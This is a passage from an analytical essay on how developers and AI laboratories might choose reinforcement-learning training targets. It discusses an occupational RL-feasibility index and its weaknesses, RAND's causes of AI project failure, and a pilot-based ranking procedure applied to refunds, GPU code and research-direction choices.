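| Observability | The relevant information is all in digital form | 5.8 |
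| Variability | Cases are alike and need little breadth of knowledge | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without operating a screen | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

The task's score rescales the average of the eight, so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100:

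$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

An occupation's score is the average score of its tasks, weighted by each task's importance to the job. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office support 53.2 and construction 7.6. Scores were highest in the eighth of ten wage bands. Among seniority levels, mid-level staff scored highest and executives lowest.

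Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced very similar rankings. The correlations between models were 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GLM-5.3 scored occupations higher, averaging 33.1 compared with about 29 for the others. The task correlations include all the zeros for physical work, on which the models nearly always agreed, so their agreement on digital work is probably lower.

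A similar effect appears when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their index with an older one by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimates whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The correlation is 0.91 across all tasks but only 0.38 across digital ones. With human ratings in place of a model's, the correlation is 0.85 across all tasks and −0.10 across digital ones. The two indices disagree most about knowledge and creative work, where a language model can save time but its output is hard to verify.

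### What the average hides

Suppose a task scores 9 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification. Its average is 8 and its index is about 78, higher than the score for data entry keyers. Yet a 1 for verification means that only rare experts can judge the work, they disagree, and they have no product to inspect, so a developer would have almost nothing to use as a reward.

The comparison is a little unfair, because an occupation's score averages many tasks, some of which must score above 76. Tasks with such uneven scores are also rare, since the eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and one factor accounts for 69% of their variation. The average may therefore rank whole occupations reasonably well, but a developer choosing one target needs to know whether that target's scores are uneven.

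Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink treat physical work as disqualifying because high scores on other dimensions can't make up for the need for a body. The same reasoning applies to verification and simulability. They call simulability a prerequisite, without which reinforcement learning is impractical, but a task that scored 1 for simulability and 10 for everything else would get 87.5 overall. They defend equal weights by saying that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more suitable than one that can be simulated but not verified, but this is a better argument for requiring both. Using the geometric mean instead of adding the scores would lower the 78 only to 65, so setting a minimum for each essential dimension would be safer.

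None of the eight dimensions covers harm. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators score above the median because their work has measurable outcomes and quick feedback from instruments. The index measures how feasible it would be to train a system for these jobs, not whether one should be used in them. It also counts methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so developers may not be able to train a system for a high-scoring task today.

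Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not validated the index against observed adoption of automation. They also didn't train models on high-scoring and low-scoring tasks to see whether the scores predict improvement, which would be the most direct test. Agreement between three language models can't replace that test, because the models may make the same mistakes about what a job involves.

An earlier study gives reason for caution about ranking occupations. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had crowdworkers rate 2,069 work activities using an extended version of the 2017 criteria. Credit authorisers ranked near the top, as they do in the newer index, but so did concierges and funeral directors. Most occupations had nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 on a five-point scale, so small rating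 errors could move an occupation far up or down the list. Scores varied far more between tasks within an occupation, so a developer will learn more from rankings of tasks than from rankings of jobs.

### What laboratories choose

AI laboratories seldom publish the list of tasks they train on, but some of their priorities are known. Coding has been prominent for several years. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that is much harder to specify. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite press reports that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. Start-ups are building virtual workplaces with email, chat and a web browser, where a model can practise an entire office job.

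Laboratories may be spending heavily on such environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Better-documented evidence comes from Scale AI, whose head of product for agents, Chetan Rane, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months before. That figure covers only one supplier, so it doesn't show how much of all AI training uses the method.

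Rane also said that laboratories' choices were diverging, with some concentrating on coding, others on products for companies and others perhaps on consumers, though he didn't say which laboratories he meant. He thought that skills learned this way carry over to new tasks to some extent, but with fundamental limits. If he is right, the choice of training tasks matters a great deal, because training a model on accounting won't automatically make it a good booking agent. Scale has an interest in this view, since it sells the training work.

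Programs can check coding work, customers pay for it, and it speeds up laboratories' own research, so the popularity of coding as a target doesn't show which of these advantages matters most. Contest mathematics is also easy to check but has few customers, which suggests that easy checking matters, although a gold medal is also good publicity. Laboratories work on computer use even though it requires expensive copies of websites, probably because so many customers would pay for it. An automated AI researcher's work would be hard to check, but the system would be useful to OpenAI even if the company never sold it.

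The divergence that Rane describes also suggests that ease of checking isn't the whole explanation. A program is equally easy for every laboratory to check, so ease of checking can't explain why their choices differ, but different customers and business plans can. Ease of checking probably determines which targets a laboratory can reach soon, while sales and research determine which of those it pursues. This conclusion is tentative because laboratories rarely say which targets they considered and rejected.

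### The bias towards measurable work

When developers choose targets that they can score, AI improves most at work that is easy to score. Researchers who study AI's effects have a similar bias. Over 70% of the experiments reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) used simple, well-defined tasks. The review classifies a task as complex if it rates highly on at least three of four features: the knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it requires. A manager who reads this literature will learn far more about how AI affects a short writing assignment than about how it affects a year-long project.

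The bias can also change the work that people do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the most measurable tasks tend to suit machines best. As machines take over those tasks, more of the work left to people is hard to judge. Employers would then find it harder to tell who is doing well, and might have to pay people more to accept the risk of being misjudged.

The retailer could make this mistake too. It wants to automate refund decisions because it has good data on them, but customers may be asking for refunds because product descriptions are misleading. If better descriptions prevented, say, 20% of the 10,000 monthly requests, the retailer would save $10,000 a month in staff time, plus the refunds themselves. This effect is harder to measure because the number of requests also changes with the season and the range of products. But the retailer could measure it with an experiment, by rewriting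 the descriptions of a random half of its products and comparing refund requests between the two halves.

Defenders of measurable targets reply that a developer can reach a broad goal through a series of measurable steps. Hassabis wants to simulate a living cell so biologists can try experiments on a computer before confirming the results in a laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single proteins, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. He suggests the next stages might be modeling a chain of interactions and then a whole yeast cell. Researchers can test predictions at every stage, and each stage is useful even if the next one fails.

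Staging works only if each step helps with the next. People once saw chess as a step towards general intelligence, but Deep Blue's methods contributed little to programs that can hold a conversation. Go proved a more useful step. Hassabis says AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, and AlphaFold both worked by learning which possibilities were plausible and searching only among those. It would have been hard to tell in advance which game would lead further. A developer can at least write down what each step should contribute to the next, and reconsider the plan if that contribution doesn't appear.

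Some parts of a broad goal may never become measurable steps. Hassabis regards asking the right question as the hardest part of science and says that current AI systems can't do it. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell predicted in 2017 that people would become more important in defining goals, even where machines were better at finding solutions.

### Why AI projects fail

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024) is based on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They described five main causes of failure:

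- People misunderstand, or fail to explain, which problem the system should solve.
- The organisation lacks the data to train a good model.
- The team cares more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem.
- The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and deploy the model.
- The problem is too difficult for current AI.

Misunderstanding the problem was the most common cause of failure. In one of RAND's examples, a company asks for a system that sets prices. It wants the price that makes the most profit, but the engineers build a system that finds the price at which the most items sell. Both targets have clear objectives and plenty of data, so the project would meet Hassabis's conditions and score well on the RL Feasibility Index. A team can use a feasibility score to spot missing data or excessive difficulty, but not to tell whether it has chosen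 the wrong problem.

Most of the people RAND interviewed were engineers rather than managers, and engineers may be quick to blame their leaders for choosing badly. The interviews also can't show how often projects fail. The widely quoted failure rate of more than 80% comes from outside estimates that RAND repeats.

### A ranking procedure

A team can combine these rules in five steps.

1. List candidate tasks. Andrew Ng, in *Which AI Applications Should You Build?*, recommends breaking jobs into tasks, because people tend to fix on the most distinctive part of a job. O\*NET lists 30 tasks for radiologists, and taking patient histories might be a better target than reading scans. He warns that this approach favours work people already do, so the team should also list results that nobody produces at present.
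2. Ask the people who would use the result what they would do differently if the system worked perfectly. If they have no answer, drop the target. This is the cheapest protection against solving the wrong problem.
3. Apply the gates. The team needs a verifier that agrees with experts on known cases, a safe way to make repeated attempts, a model that already succeeds sometimes, and a limit on harm that it can enforce. If a target fails one gate, the team should narrow it or set it aside, however well it does on the others.
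4. Rank the remaining targets by expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the gain, minus the cost.
5. Run a pilot of the best one, beginning with whatever the team is least sure about.

Suppose a target has a chance *q* of being feasible, would be worth *V* if it worked, and would cost *B* to build. If a pilot costs *K* and reliably shows whether the target is feasible, it is worth running when

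$$K < (1-q)\,B \quad \text{and} \quad K < q\,(V-B)$$

The left-hand condition compares the pilot with building the system straight away, and the right-hand one with doing nothing. Suppose the refund system would cost $60,000 to build, has a 70% chance of working and would gain $208,800 in its first year. A pilot is worth running if it costs less than $18,000.

Pilots can also make unlikely targets worth trying. A $1 million project with a 5% chance of returning $4 million loses $800,000 on average. If a $50,000 pilot can show whether the project would fail, the team can cancel it before spending the $1 million, and the average result becomes a $100,000 gain. Real pilots are sometimes wrong, which reduces these benefits, but a team that can test ideas cheaply has less reason to restrict itself to safe ones.

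The team should write a stopping rule before the pilot begins, with a budget, a deadline and a minimum result. Early progress on a broad task comes mostly from the common cases, so a team that decides as it goes will nearly always have some recent improvement to justify continuing. A stopping rule is compatible with RAND's advice that leaders commit a team to a problem for at least a year, because the retailer can stay committed to reducing the cost of refunds and still abandon a particular system after six weeks.

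### Three targets compared

The table applies the procedure to the retailer's simple refunds and to two targets that an AI laboratory might consider. "Faster GPU code" means rewriting a calculation to run faster on a graphics processor. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Simple refunds | Faster GPU code | Choosing research directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three types of request | One calculation on one kind of processor | Any question the laboratory could study |
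| Success criterion | The auditors' questions | The same results in less time | Experts disagree |
| Feedback | Next day, or at once on settled past requests | Seconds or minutes | Months or years |
| Harm from errors | Wrong payments, limited by a daily cap | Wrong results in every program that uses the code | Wasted budgets and missed discoveries |
| Value | About $17,400 a month | Depends on the computing bill | Possibly enormous, but hard to estimate |
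| Pilot | 190 audited recommendations | One calculation and a fixed budget | 100 pairs of past experiments |
| Stop if | Two samples each have more than five errors | No gain survives repeated timing | The model gets fewer than 59 pairs right |
| Decision | Run the pilot | Run it if the bill is large | Narrow the target first |

The refund pilot uses the earlier test, which allows up to five errors in 190 decisions, while staff still make the real decisions. The audits cost $950. If a system has a 2% error rate, allowing one repeat with a new sample raises its chance of passing from 82% to 97%. The repeat would also raise the chance of passing for a system at the break-even error rate, from 4% to 8%, so the rule shouldn't allow more than one.

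GPU code is the easiest of the three to score, though the verifier should test it on inputs that the system hasn't seen. The value of faster code depends on how much the developer spends on training. When AlphaEvolve made one calculation 23% faster, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation took up about 5% of that time. A 1% saving is worth $1 million to a company that spends $100 million on training, but $1,000 to one that spends $100,000. The smaller company should probably choose another target, even though this one is just as easy to check.

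Choosing research directions doesn't meet the requirement that a target have a verifier, and METR's tests of judgement give little reason to expect current models to do it well without one. A narrower target is predicting which of two proposed experiments will produce the larger improvement. The laboratory can test this on pairs of its own past experiments, provided the results aren't in the model's training data. A model guessing at random would get 59 or more of 100 pairs right less than 5% of the time.

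The laboratory should give the same pairs to researchers who don't know the results. If they get 65 right and the model gets 70, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the laboratory would need several hundred pairs to find out which is better. The test also leaves out every idea the laboratory rejected without trying, and some of those may have been the best. If the model does well, the laboratory could let it choose a small share of new experiments, including some the researchers would have turned down.
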